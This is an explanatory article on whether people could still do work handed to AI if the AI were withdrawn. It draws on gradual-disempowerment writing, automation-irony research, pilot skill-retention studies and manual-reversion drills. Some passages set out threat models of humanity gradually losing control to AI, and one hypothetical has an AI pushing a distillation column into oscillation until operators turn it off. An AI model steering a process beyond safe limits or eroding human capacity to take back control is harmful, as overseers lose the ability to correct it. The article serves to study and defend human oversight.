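# Retained human fallback competence as a test of safe delegation to AI

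## What the test asks and how a pass is defined

Human fallback competence is people's ability to do a job without the AI system that normally does it. Hospitals, banks, utilities and government offices now use AI for work their own staff used to do. One proposed test of whether this reliance has gone too far is to ask whether people could still do each job without the AI.

A *delegated function* is a job with a definable output, such as keeping aircraft apart or deciding benefit claims, that people have handed to an automated system. Without a definable output, nobody could tell whether people were managing the job. *Withdrawal* means that the AI stops working or people stop trusting it, whether because of an outage, an attack, a legal order or a deliberate shutdown.

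AI models are sometimes withdrawn from use. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both off for every customer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how authorities can halt AI systems, reports that access returned in stages, the last on July 1. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it was shut off, too short a time for anyone to forget how to work without it. If a model had run a claims office for five years, the staff might no longer know how to do the work themselves.

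The test draws on three bodies of work, and no single paper defines it in full. Human-factors research, the study of people working with machines, describes how people lose competence. Financial regulators' rules on operational resilience supply the idea of a longest tolerable disruption. Recent writing on how people might gradually lose influence over society gives the reason for setting a threshold.

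### Why look for a line

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase to mean a loss of human influence through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without a sudden takeover. They argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests because none of them could run without human participation. The conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, gives the example of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits. Such a state has little incentive to represent its citizens because it no longer depends on their labour.

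In this account, human competence can decline without anyone acting foolishly. A manager who replaces twenty analysts with a cheaper and more accurate system is deciding sensibly, and a manager who refuses may lose the business to one who accepts. Competence can even decline before AI overtakes it, because people and firms invest less in skills that they expect AI to overtake. Together, these decisions may produce an outcome nobody would have chosen, yet no single decision marks the point where somebody should have stopped. Kulveit and colleagues leave open whether the process has key thresholds or tipping points.

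The fallback test is meant to provide a threshold for pausing automation, one job at a time. If an office automates 60% of its claims, then 65%, then 70%, the percentages alone don't show when it should pause. Under the test, the office checks at each step whether its staff could take the work back. The answer is yes or no, and it can change from one step to the next.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual analysis of routes to catastrophe, gives a related reason. It breaks permanent disempowerment into stages: people transfer consequential authority to AI, their agency erodes, and then the realistic means of restoring it disappear. Delegation alone does not complete that sequence, because people may keep real decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Fallback competence is one of the things, though not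 the only one, that would make a replacement option real. Whether it is the right criterion for safe delegation is a separate dispute.

Other writers put the threshold elsewhere. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", the point beyond which institutions can no longer rebuild lost human capacity by normal means, because rebuilding would be too expensive to justify when they could simply use the AI. The paper leaves the threshold's value as a research question. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, study the same problem with a mathematical model in which human capability and delegation affect each other. They assume that learning requires existing capability and practice, and that people forget skills they don't use. After calibrating the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation,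 they find a critical threshold, which they link to irreversible dependency.

Both of these lines concern whether lost competence could ever be recovered. The fallback test is stricter and has a much shorter horizon, because people must be able to do the job soon enough to prevent harm. An organisation can fail it badly and still be far from the point where recovery becomes impossible.

*Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum* (2026) sets the threshold at comprehension rather than performance. It argues that below a certain level of human understanding, oversight becomes a formality and people can no longer contest what the system does. A retired claims officer could pass a test of comprehension but fail one of performance, because they might see at once that a decision is wrong yet be far too slow to decide a day's caseload. Performance has the practical advantage that a tester can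 measure it by switching off the AI and counting the cases people complete.

### Bainbridge's argument

The case for expecting people to fail is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate as much of the operators' work as they can, which is the easy, frequent part. Operators keep the rare, difficult work that the designers could not work out how to automate, and they must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

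When automation takes over the easy work, operators lose the practice that work gave them. Bainbridge notes that when an experienced operator moves a process from one level to another, they make the fewest possible adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new value, while under an inexperienced operator it swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills decay without use, especially fine judgements of timing and of how far to turn a control. A former expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may therefore have become a novice again. This loss of a skill that a person once had is called *deskilling*.

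Knowledge also deteriorates without use. People recall best what they recall often, and they build a working understanding of a plant only by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge argues that classroom teaching without practice does not replace this, because the trainee has no framework for making sense of what is taught.

When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, and it needs unusual handling. An operator who is out of practice cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment a minute earlier, and correcting such adjustments adds work. Bainbridge concludes that the person taking over needs to be more skilled and less burdened than average, but automation tends to leave operators who are neither.

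Even a perfectly skilled operator who takes over from an automatic system without notice would lack a current picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for this. Watching the screens beforehand doesn't solve the problem, because vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot sustain effective attention for more than about thirty minutes on a display where almost nothing happens.

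Her remark about generations matters most for AI. The automated plants of 1983 relied on monitors who had been manual operators, and later operators could not be expected to acquire the same skills. *Never-skilling* is this failure of newcomers to learn a job that the machine has always done, as distinct from the loss of a skill they once had. An organisation can miss it for as long as its older staff stay.

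Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, having them practice on simulators. She noted that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has anticipated. Some operators evidently wanted the practice, since she knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the largest investment in operator training.

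*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, and adds that users may never develop the basic skills they need to intervene. It also describes experts relying too much on AI for work just outside their specialty, such as an experienced programmer who has an agent write code in an unfamiliar language.

Bainbridge's paper gives the test only limited support, for two reasons. First, it is an argument supported by scattered earlier studies, and it does not measure how fast any skill fades. Later researchers did measure this, notably in pilots. Second, the argument is weaker when people have time. Bainbridge ends by observing that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, and that the trouble comes when they have to hurry. A clerk with a week to decide a claim is in a far better position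 than a reactor operator with a minute.

### Seventy-two hours without AI

The closest direct statement of the test in AI-safety discussion is whether an institution could keep its core operations going for 72 hours, under stress, if its AI became unavailable this week. The test is modeled on airline pilots, who are expected to fly by hand when the automation fails.

Under the proposal, an organisation with real fallback has written down when the AI must hand back control. Its operators know who may switch the AI off and have rehearsed the change to manual working, and its leaders have watched them keep the system within safety and quality limits without the AI. Fallback is fake if it is only an entry in a risk register that staff will "switch to manual", which nobody has tried.

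*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction for British financial firms, in stronger terms. Firms routinely name human oversight as their safeguard against AI failure. Shelby accepts this only if the manual process has staff who can still work without the AI and who practise it often enough to keep it usable. Where a firm has dismantled the manual process or let it decay, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional", regardless of what is in the firm's risk register.

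The 72-hour proposal goes into most detail on a petrochemical unit. It lists triggers of several sorts:

- signs of trouble in the AI itself, such as corrupted sensor data or a process that starts to oscillate after the AI changes a setting;
- pressure, temperature or gas readings that approach the limits at which the plant's safety systems would act;
- an operator's judgement that the AI's advice conflicts with what the plant is visibly doing, or a security team's suspicion that someone has tampered with it.

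Any one of these conditions is enough to reduce the AI to an adviser or to turn it off. The operator at the console may declare the emergency without waiting for a remote AI team. The shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off and when to escalate to an emergency shutdown. Security staff contain and investigate the fault but cannot veto urgent safety decisions. The suggested target for reaching safe manual control is 30 minutes, by which time the unit must be demonstrably stable and within its prescribed limits without AI. The AI then returns as an adviser, while people keep running the unit and compare their decisions with its recommendations.

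The proposal includes a hypothetical scenario in which an AI system has helped to run a distillation column for three years. The AI begins to recommend aggressive settings, the column oscillates, and the operators turn the AI off. They expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes but find that it could take considerably longer, partly because newer staff do not know what normal manual settings look like. One junior operator has never run the column without the AI. Finding out what would really happen requires a *manual-reversion drill*, a planned exercise in which people switch off or ignore the automation and do the work themselves. The scenario only suggests what such a drill might look for.

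The test period ought to depend on the function being tested, so the choice of 72 hours is open to question. The Anthropic withdrawal lasted 19 days, so an institution that could manage only three would have passed the test and then run out of people or stamina with more than two weeks left. But a control room that has to stabilise a column within half an hour will have succeeded or failed long before the third day.

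Unlike many institutions, chemical plants also have emergency shutdown systems that work independently of the AI and can bring a unit to a safe state within seconds or tens of seconds. A column that has shut down is safe but produces nothing, and whether that counts as coping depends on who needs the product. Bainbridge advised shutting down automatically wherever doing so is simple and cheap. The hard cases are those where stopping itself causes harm, such as an aircraft in the air or a hospital ward.

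### The conditions for a pass

To get from the question to a verdict, a tester has to fix some quantities in advance.

*Minimum service* is the lowest output and quality at which an organisation avoids serious harm, usually well below normal output. Perez proposes a legal duty on hospitals, banks and utilities to sustain a defined minimum of essential services through an AI interruption, enough to sort patients by urgency, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Perez would leave the level to rules for each sector, because the harm from an interruption varies by sector. As Perez reads them, neither AI law nor the older American continuity rules for health data, electricity and banking currently impose such a duty.

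*Takeover time* runs from withdrawal until people reach minimum service. *Tolerable interruption* is the longest period below minimum service before serious harm occurs. British financial regulators already use a concept similar to tolerable interruption. They require firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the maximum disruption the firm could tolerate, and to stay within it under severe but plausible conditions.

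Let *T* be the takeover time and *L* the tolerable interruption. Let *R* be the time, also counted from withdrawal, at which the AI returns or something replaces it. At any time *t*, people produce an output *q(t)* with an error rate *e(t)*. The minimum service is *m* and the highest acceptable error rate is *E*. People pass if

*T* ≤ *L*, and

*q(t)* ≥ *m* and *e(t)* ≤ *E* at every moment from *T* to *R*.

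The test includes an error limit because an office could otherwise clear its backlog in time by approving every claim unread. Shelby similarly argues that firms should set tolerances for correctness as well as availability, because AI services can stay online and on time while their answers get steadily worse.

Since minimum service concerns serious harm, the consistent choice for *E* is the error rate at which serious harm begins, which someone has to estimate for each function. If the tester instead demands the AI's accuracy, people will fail at any job where the AI is better than they ever were, and that advantage may be why the organisation bought the AI. The standard that people met before the AI came is easier to meet, but it may be out of date.

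To pass, people must keep the service running until *R*, so a burst of effort they can't sustain that long is not enough. Staff who cancel their leave and work fourteen-hour days can keep almost any service running for a weekend. Often nobody knows *R* on the day of withdrawal, so the tester has to assume a value, such as 72 hours. If the AI happens to return before *L* has run out, no serious harm follows whether or not people coped, and the episode is weak evidence about what they could have done in a longer one.

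### An invented benefits office

The following case and its numbers are invented. An AI system decides 10,000 benefit claims a day. The office has set its tolerable interruption at three weeks and its minimum service at 3,000 claims a day, which covers the claimants who have no other income. The office still employs 120 clerks who can each decide 20 claims a day by themselves.

On the day the AI becomes unavailable, the office's 120 clerks can decide 20 claims each, or 2,400 in total. To decide 3,000, the office needs 150 clerks, 30 more than it has. Training takes six weeks, so even if 30 recruits start that day, the takeover time is six weeks. The tolerable interruption is three weeks, so the office fails the test.

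The 120 clerks have *fallback competence*, the ability to perform the function without the AI. The office is short of *fallback capacity*, which is how much of the function its people could perform given their number, tools and records. In the simplest case, capacity is the number of competent people multiplied by what each can do in a day. An office can also be short of competence rather than staff. If this office had 400 clerks, but 280 of them had only ever checked the AI's decisions and could not make their own, a calculation based on the staffing table would give a capacity of 8,000 a day, while the office could still decide only 2,400.

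An office with too few competent clerks needs to hire or borrow more, while an office whose clerks cannot decide claims needs to train them. Shelby's stylised contact-centre example shows how an organisation can lose capacity. A firm gives its first-line customer queries to an AI assistant and keeps enough human agents to handle the full volume. Shelby argues that the danger lies less in the assistant's failure than in the temptation to cut the agents below the number the fallback requires. The firm would then have too few agents, even if those who remained were as skilled as before. *AI Debris* (2026), on what failed AI systems leave behind, adds that organisations often expect competence to return by itself once they remove a system, but may find that they lack skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in human judgement.

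The definition is also weak in that it treats an office that decides 2,400 claims a day and an office that decides none as equally below minimum service. The first leaves 600 urgent claims undecided each working day, or 9,000 by the end of the third week. The second would reach 9,000 in three working days. If harm depends on how many people are left without money, the tolerable interruption should be shorter when the shortfall is larger, and a careful tester would set more than one figure.

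The minimum level of service can also rise over time. Even at the full 3,000 decisions a day, the backlog of less urgent claims grows by 7,000 a day and reaches 210,000 after thirty working days. By then some of those claimants will have spent their savings, and their claims will have become urgent. A level of service that prevents serious harm in the first month may therefore be too low by the third.

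### What changes the verdict

Small changes to the same invented office reverse the result or make it much worse.

| Change | Decisions a day at withdrawal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 × 20 = 2,400 | Fail: 30 clerks short, six weeks to train them |
| Four weeks' notice, with training from the first day | 120 × 20 = 2,400 | Pass: the recruits are ready two weeks after withdrawal |
| A simple benefits calculator still works | 120 × 25 = 3,000 | Pass at once |
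| The AI system held the case records | 120 × 10 = 1,200 | Fail: 180 clerks short |
| Clerks must slow down to stay under the error limit | 120 × 15 = 1,800 | Fail: 80 clerks short |
| A neighbouring office lends 30 clerks | 150 × 20 = 3,000 | Pass once they arrive |

Notice lets the office prepare before the AI is withdrawn. This office needs at least three weeks' notice, which a planned retirement of the AI would surely give. An outage or an attack gives none, and a legal order can give almost none. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. A result for a planned shutdown therefore can't be assumed to hold under attack.

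Warning can even be negative, when a failure starts before anyone notices it. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model that still answers every application on time while its decisions become less accurate, because the firm has begun to serve a new kind of customer. If the benefits AI had wrongly refused urgent claims for two weeks before anyone noticed, the clerks would have one week left to reach minimum service, since claimants could bear only three weeks in total.

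The test is not useful for failures that develop within a few seconds, because no amount of human skill would produce a pass. Bainbridge held that only a reliable automatic response will do in such cases, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The fallback therefore has to be another machine, and a fail does not reflect badly on the operators.

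The tester has to state exactly which tools are withdrawn. In the petrochemical proposal, the operators keep their ordinary control screens, wired alarms, emergency stops, plant diagrams and written procedures. They lose the AI's suggested settings, its sorting of alarms and its forecasts of equipment failure. Bainbridge worried that operators who had become highly practised with computer-generated displays might lose those displays too in an emergency.

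The remaining tools might include another AI. *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, a short forum proposal, would have providers prepare to shut down a dangerous model and switch its users to a weaker, more trustworthy one or to software without AI. In its example, a company's cyber-defence model comes under suspicion and the provider reroutes the work to the previous model. Shelby's scheme likewise counts a dependency as "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort. Either arrangement may keep a service running, which could reasonably satisfy a regulator concerned with continuity, but neither shows that a person can do the job. This matters when the reason for withdrawal also applies to the substitute, as it would if the provider itself had failed or people had come to distrust the older model too.

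Whether the test examines individuals or the whole group matters as much as the tools. In the invented office, all 120 clerks would pass an individual examination, but the office fails. A team may also cope because of two veterans, even though most of its members would fail alone. Not every person or job needs testing. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) uses the phrase "governable dependence" for reliance that people can observe, that suits the role, and that preserves the abilities the role still needs. Someone whose job is to supervise, contest or recover a system needs abilities that a casual user can give up with little harm. The paper doesn't specify which abilities those are, so whoever runs the test has to decide first which functions are worth testing.

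A whole sector can fail even though each of its members has a plausible plan. The neighbouring office in the table can lend thirty clerks because its own AI is still running. If both offices rent the same model from the same provider, both lose it at the same time, and the neighbour needs its own clerks. If twelve benefits offices share that model and each plans to borrow thirty clerks from one of the others, none of them can do so during an outage. Shelby makes this point about banks, which tend to build on the same few outside models and cannot tell how many other banks would fail with them.

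## Which flying skills fade when automation flies

Bainbridge's argument leaves open how much skill operators lose and which skills they lose first. Researchers have studied airline pilots most closely, because pilots have worked with automation for decades and can safely fly without it in a simulator. Cockpit automation is mostly not AI in the modern sense, so the findings apply to AI only by analogy. They do show that people can remain able to do some parts of a job but not others.

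### What each system takes over

A pilot flying by instruments has to read them, work out a correction and move the controls. The pilot must also know where the aircraft is and what comes next, and notice when an instrument is wrong. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) describe how separate systems have taken over each of these tasks.

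| System | What it does | What the pilot practises less |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and autothrottle | Move the flight controls and set engine thrust | Controlling the aircraft by hand |
| Flight director | Works out how the controls should move and displays this as steering cues | Scanning the instruments and choosing a correction |
| Flight management computer | Stores the route, calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks position and starts each new leg | Keeping track of position and planning the next step |
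| Crew alerting system | Monitors other systems, reports failures and often recommends a response | Noticing and diagnosing faults |

Turning off the autopilot therefore returns only part of the work to the pilot. A pilot who follows the flight director's cues moves the controls but hardly needs to interpret the instruments. Pilots call flying without either system "raw data" flying.

Airline pilots can stay in practice by occasionally switching systems off, which many airlines allow, and by checking the automation's work, which standard procedure calls for. For example, when the computer calculates a new point at which to begin the descent, the crew should do their own rough calculation. Whether pilots keep their skills may depend on whether they actually do these checks.

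### Four months without flying

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published a simulator study of how well people retain flying skills after they stop flying altogether. They trained two groups, one with twice as much practice as the other, and tested both again after four months. The participants could still control the aircraft, with some measures slipping too little to affect operation, but they had forgotten enough of the procedures for it to matter in practice.

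This is where later research gets its distinction between motor and cognitive skills. Motor skills, such as holding a heading, last well once people have learned them thoroughly. Cognitive skills, such as recalling the next step, picturing the aircraft's position or recognising an abnormal reading, need more frequent practice however well people first learned them. Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether the same difference appears in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation.

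### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines took part, seven captains and nine first officers. They had flown an average of 17,844 hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. In a simulator, they flew into Memphis, where most had never landed. A 747 pilot working with the researchers acted as copilot, carrying out whatever tasks the participants delegated but not pointing out their mistakes.

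All 16 pilots had learned to fly on raw data. Eleven still flew at least sometimes with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two practised with both off.

The first part of the experiment tested hand control. The pilots followed a route from the flight management computer in three ways: with full automation, by hand with the flight director, and by hand on raw data. To save time, the researchers used full automation only for the arrival. The pilots hand-flew the final approach and the missed approach, which is the climb away from a runway when a landing isn't possible. An error meant straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or letting the course needle reach the end of its scale.

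Flying on raw data, the pilots went off course once in 48 assignments during the arrival. On final approach, one of the 16 pilots strayed from the radio beam marking the runway's centreline, and two strayed from the beam marking the descent path. These pilots noticed quickly and broke off the approach.

The pilots had more trouble with speed. During the missed approach, they failed to meet 12 of 32 speed assignments when flying on raw data, compared with 2 of 32 with the flight director. (The article's text reverses this comparison, but its odds ratio of 9 matches the counts in its table.) Their hand control was mostly intact but weaker in the busiest phase of the flight.

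### Losing the flight computer

Next the researchers took away the flight management computer. The pilots had to navigate with a paper chart and ground radio beacons, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised.

They had not forgotten how to work the equipment. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, 15 reached it, and all of them held their speed. The trouble came afterwards:

- Four pilots failed to descend to an altitude that they had read from the chart and said aloud.
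- Seven misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot see the runway must climb away. Four of these had not set the final approach course and passed two nautical miles or more to the east of the point. The other three announced it at least three miles too early or too late.
- Three went below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after the missed approach.

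Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without any of these errors. Casner and colleagues attribute the serious errors to pilots failing to go back to the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. The computer normally does most of this and shows the result on a map.

### Three hidden failures

The researchers also disabled the alerting system without telling the pilots and introduced three instrument faults. The first two affected only the pilot's own altimeter and heading indicator, so correct readings were available elsewhere in the cockpit. The third made every airspeed reading wrong.

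| Pilots, out of 16, who | Lagging altimeter | Skewed heading indicator | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from altitude or heading, or reached the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault, but their aircraft often still left the intended flight path. All five pilots who failed to check another altimeter strayed from their altitude.

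When the airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots identified the problem, and 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots resolved the problem with no more than two warnings, while the other half had between four and thirteen.

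Pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher courses did no better on such problems than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may practise a few familiar failures in these courses and remain unprepared for others.

### Where the pilots' minds were

About every two minutes, except during the hidden failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. They reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time with full automation, compared with 7% when flying by hand on raw data.

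Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors without the computer (*r* = .56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed reading was false (*r* = .76). Mind-wandering did not correlate significantly with errors in controlling the plane by hand. Casner and colleagues think this suggests that pilots keep their cognitive skills by following what the automation is doing, and lose them when they let it run unwatched.

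If so, people could stay competent without ever switching the automation off, provided they paid attention. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. With 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .1 to .8 for the first correlation and from about .4 to .9 for the second. The researchers measured attention and errors in the same session, so pilots who were already weaker navigators may have been less inclined to follow the route. Casner and colleagues doubt that people can learn to stay attentive to a system that seldom fails, which was also Bainbridge's worry about monitoring. They also suggest more frequent practice, possibly on computer-based simulators.

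In this part of the study, a correlation of .56 means that mind-wandering accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in navigation errors among the pilots. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) cites this figure as a 30% decline in cognitive skill over four months without practice, but Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and did not measure change over time.

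The study's main weakness as evidence of fading is that it has no scores from before these pilots began to rely on automation. All of them had trained in beacon navigation, but nobody can say how well they once did it. The sample was a small group of volunteers. The silent copilot probably made the results look worse than a real crew's, since a second pilot might have caught a wrong heading or a missed descent.

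The good result for hand control may not last, because the pilots studied were veterans who had first learned to fly by hand. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer hold if flight schools give less attention to basic control and instrument scanning. Newer pilots would then lack these skills because they never properly learned them, which is called never-skilling.

### Recent practice and hand control

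Other studies are less reassuring about hand control. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline, and he and his colleagues published the work as a journal article in 2010. Each pilot flew a raw-data approach and missed approach in a simulator with one engine shut down and a crosswind. An examiner rated 78% of the pilots as flying to a desirable standard and the other 22% as "tolerable", meaning that they did not necessarily endanger the aircraft but should not serve as an example to others.

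All of these pilots had just passed the airline's annual licence check. The check may still have been hard enough, because a fallback test requires only minimum service, which a tolerable pilot may well provide. But a pass alone would not have shown how close some of them were to the limit.

Ebbatson then found that the pilots' flying was more closely related to the number of approaches they had flown by hand in the previous month than to their career hours in less automated aircraft. With total flying hours held constant, pilots who had flown more approaches by hand that month kept a steadier airspeed on the approach (*r* = −.44 between recent approaches and variation in speed). Career hours in less automated aircraft had no significant relation to how accurately pilots held their path or speed, though pilots with more of these hours tended to make smaller control movements.

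Some of these correlations may be due to chance. Ebbatson examined about seventy measures of performance, of which three or four would reach significance by chance alone. Twelve correlated significantly with recent practice and six with career experience. Good pilots may also choose to fly by hand more often, so recent practice could partly reflect skill rather than cause it.

*Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study, found a similar result among 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew a raw-data approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school.

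Different measurements may explain part of the difference from the 747 study. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as a needle at the end of its scale. A pilot can become noticeably less precise without making an error that large. Whether the lost precision matters depends on how much margin for error the pilot has.

Pilots can misjudge their own flying skill, so asking them about it is not enough without testing them. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. Their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate, although they believed they had kept a high level of skill. In Ebbatson's study, about 77% of pilots thought that flying automated aircraft had made their hand flying worse, yet most of them flew well.

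### How quickly control fades

Unlike these studies, *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks* (Wijlens, Zaal and Pool, 2020) followed the same people over time. Its participants were 38 beginners at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, chosen because working pilots could not stop flying for the length of an experiment.

The participants used a sidestick to make a simulated aircraft follow constantly changing targets for its pitch (nose up or down) and roll (banking left or right). They trained for 100 runs of 90 seconds, spread over four days. Wijlens and colleagues then split them into three groups of 12 or 13. The first group came back after six months, the second after three and six months, and the third after two, four and six months.

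By the end of training, the average error was about 1.3 degrees in pitch and 1.8 in roll. When each group first returned, the error had risen, by an average of 0.19 degrees in pitch (about 15%) and 0.58 in roll (about 33%). Participants were still far better than they had been as beginners. They lost more skill in roll, which they had learned more slowly and practised less after mastering it.

People who returned after two months had lost about as much control skill as those who returned after six, although the researchers had expected little loss at first and faster loss later. Wijlens and colleagues infer that control skill drops quickly in the first months and then levels off. This inference rests on finding no significant difference between small groups, which is weak evidence that no difference exists. The researchers recommend repeating the experiment with groups at least twice as large.

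To compare learning with relearning, they fitted a curve to the errors:

*y(i)* = *p*ₐ + (1 − *F*)^*i* (*p*₀ − *p*ₐ)

Here *y(i)* is the error on run *i*, *p*₀ the starting error, *p*ₐ the level at which the error settles and *F* the share of the remaining gap that a person closes with each run. In the group that had six months off, *F* for pitch was about 6% during training and 23% on return. Halving the gap takes about ten runs at the first rate and about three at the second. Both groups that had lost skill by the six-month test relearned faster than they had first learned.

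The timing of practice may matter too. After five runs, the two-month group had returned to its earlier standard, but the three-month group had not fully recovered. Wijlens (2019) analysed the same experiment in *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, using a model of how people respond to errors, and found a decay curve of the same shape.

If skill drops early, a fallback test given just after a refresher course would overstate how well people will perform a few months later. But the Delft curve covers only hand control, so it doesn't show how fast pilots lose the ability to navigate or diagnose a fault.

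### Air France Flight 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The accident began with the kind of fault that Casner and colleagues later simulated. France's accident investigator, the BEA, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The airspeed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a backup mode. The captain had left the cockpit, so two copilots were flying. Their control inputs destabilised the aircraft, and it stalled.

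The BEA found serious problems with how the copilots flew. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* recounts that neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure and neither had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither mentioned it. FlightGlobal quotes the BEA's explanation that the excessive inputs could have come from startle and "emotional shock" when the autopilot disconnected, made worse by the lack of training. Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Air France crash in Atlantic blames pilots, training* (2012) also reported that investigators blamed poor training for the crew's errors.

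These findings describe copilots who had never learned to fly by hand at that altitude, so they are not evidence that the copilots had lost the skill. The causes also went beyond the crew. Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes were deficient and had begun modifying aircraft two days earlier, AVweb notes, while the European regulator had decided not to make the change mandatory. The cockpit did not directly display the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which determines whether an aircraft stalls.

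Surprise is one reason to expect worse results in the air than in a simulator. Most of Casner's pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, whereas one of the copilots on Flight 447 pulled it up sharply. But Casner's pilots knew they were in an experiment. Ebbatson says pilots usually do better in simulator tests than in real flight, especially when something abnormal happens.

### What a check of hand control would miss

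In the 747 experiment, at least 13 of the 16 pilots stayed on both runway beams when they flew an approach with the autopilot and flight director off. Without the flight management computer, only one of the same 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. The second exercise was longer and gave them more chances to make mistakes, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an airline that tested fallback competence only by checking hand control would have passed many pilots who could not reliably keep track of where they were.

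The tester therefore has to withdraw every system that could fail in the situation under test, including those that only supply information or choose the next step. An alerting system is easy to overlook because its absence has no effect until something else fails. To test whether pilots can manage without it, the tester has to switch it off and then introduce a fault. The score should depend on what happens to the aircraft, because nearly all the pilots reached the stall warning even though 15 had correctly diagnosed the false airspeed.

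The same applies to work that involves no motor skill. In the invented benefits office, the AI may calculate payments, decide which rule applies to a claim and flag records that look wrong. A clerk might still calculate a payment correctly but no longer notice that the claimant's income record belongs to someone else. A drill that gives clerks complete, accurate files already sorted by rule would test only the calculation.

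## Running plants, grids and air traffic by hand

A pilot who switches off the autopilot still has working controls within reach, but people who run a refinery or a power grid mostly work from screens, sometimes many miles from the equipment, and may have no other way to control it if the computers fail. To take over, they need not only skill but also enough colleagues, a record of what has to be done, and equipment that a person can operate on the spot. Power distributors in Ukraine, the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro and the British air traffic service NATS have all had to work without their usual automation, and each ran short of something different.

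### How a plant runs itself

Suppose a tank has to stay half full. A sensor measures the level, and a controller (a small computer) compares the reading with the target and opens or closes a valve to correct any difference. A large plant has hundreds or thousands of control loops like this one. The operator watches them on a screen, changes the targets and responds to alarms. In many plants, software called advanced process control also adjusts the targets. Where the equipment is spread over a region, as in a power grid, dispatchers use a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which brings readings to a control room and carries commands back.

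"Running by hand" can therefore mean different things. An operator may switch one controller to manual and set its valve from the screen, which still requires a working screen and network. If those have failed, somebody has to walk or drive to the valve and turn it. If the failed computers also held customers' orders or flight plans, people have to recreate that information before they can act on it.

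A plant's emergency shutdown system has its own sensors, logic and valves. When the pressure in a vessel passes a fixed limit, the system cuts off the feed or vents the gas. Engineers often fit three sensors and have the system act when two agree, so that a single faulty sensor can neither shut the plant down nor prevent a shutdown. They also choose valves that a spring closes if the power or air supply fails. The plant does not need a skilled operator, or anyone present, to reach a safe state.

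This protection works only against dangers that engineers foresaw, and only for functions that can safely stop. If a paint factory's customers have a month's stock, its minimum service may be zero, in which case it would pass the fallback test with no competent operators. A power grid, however, cannot shut down without causing a blackout.

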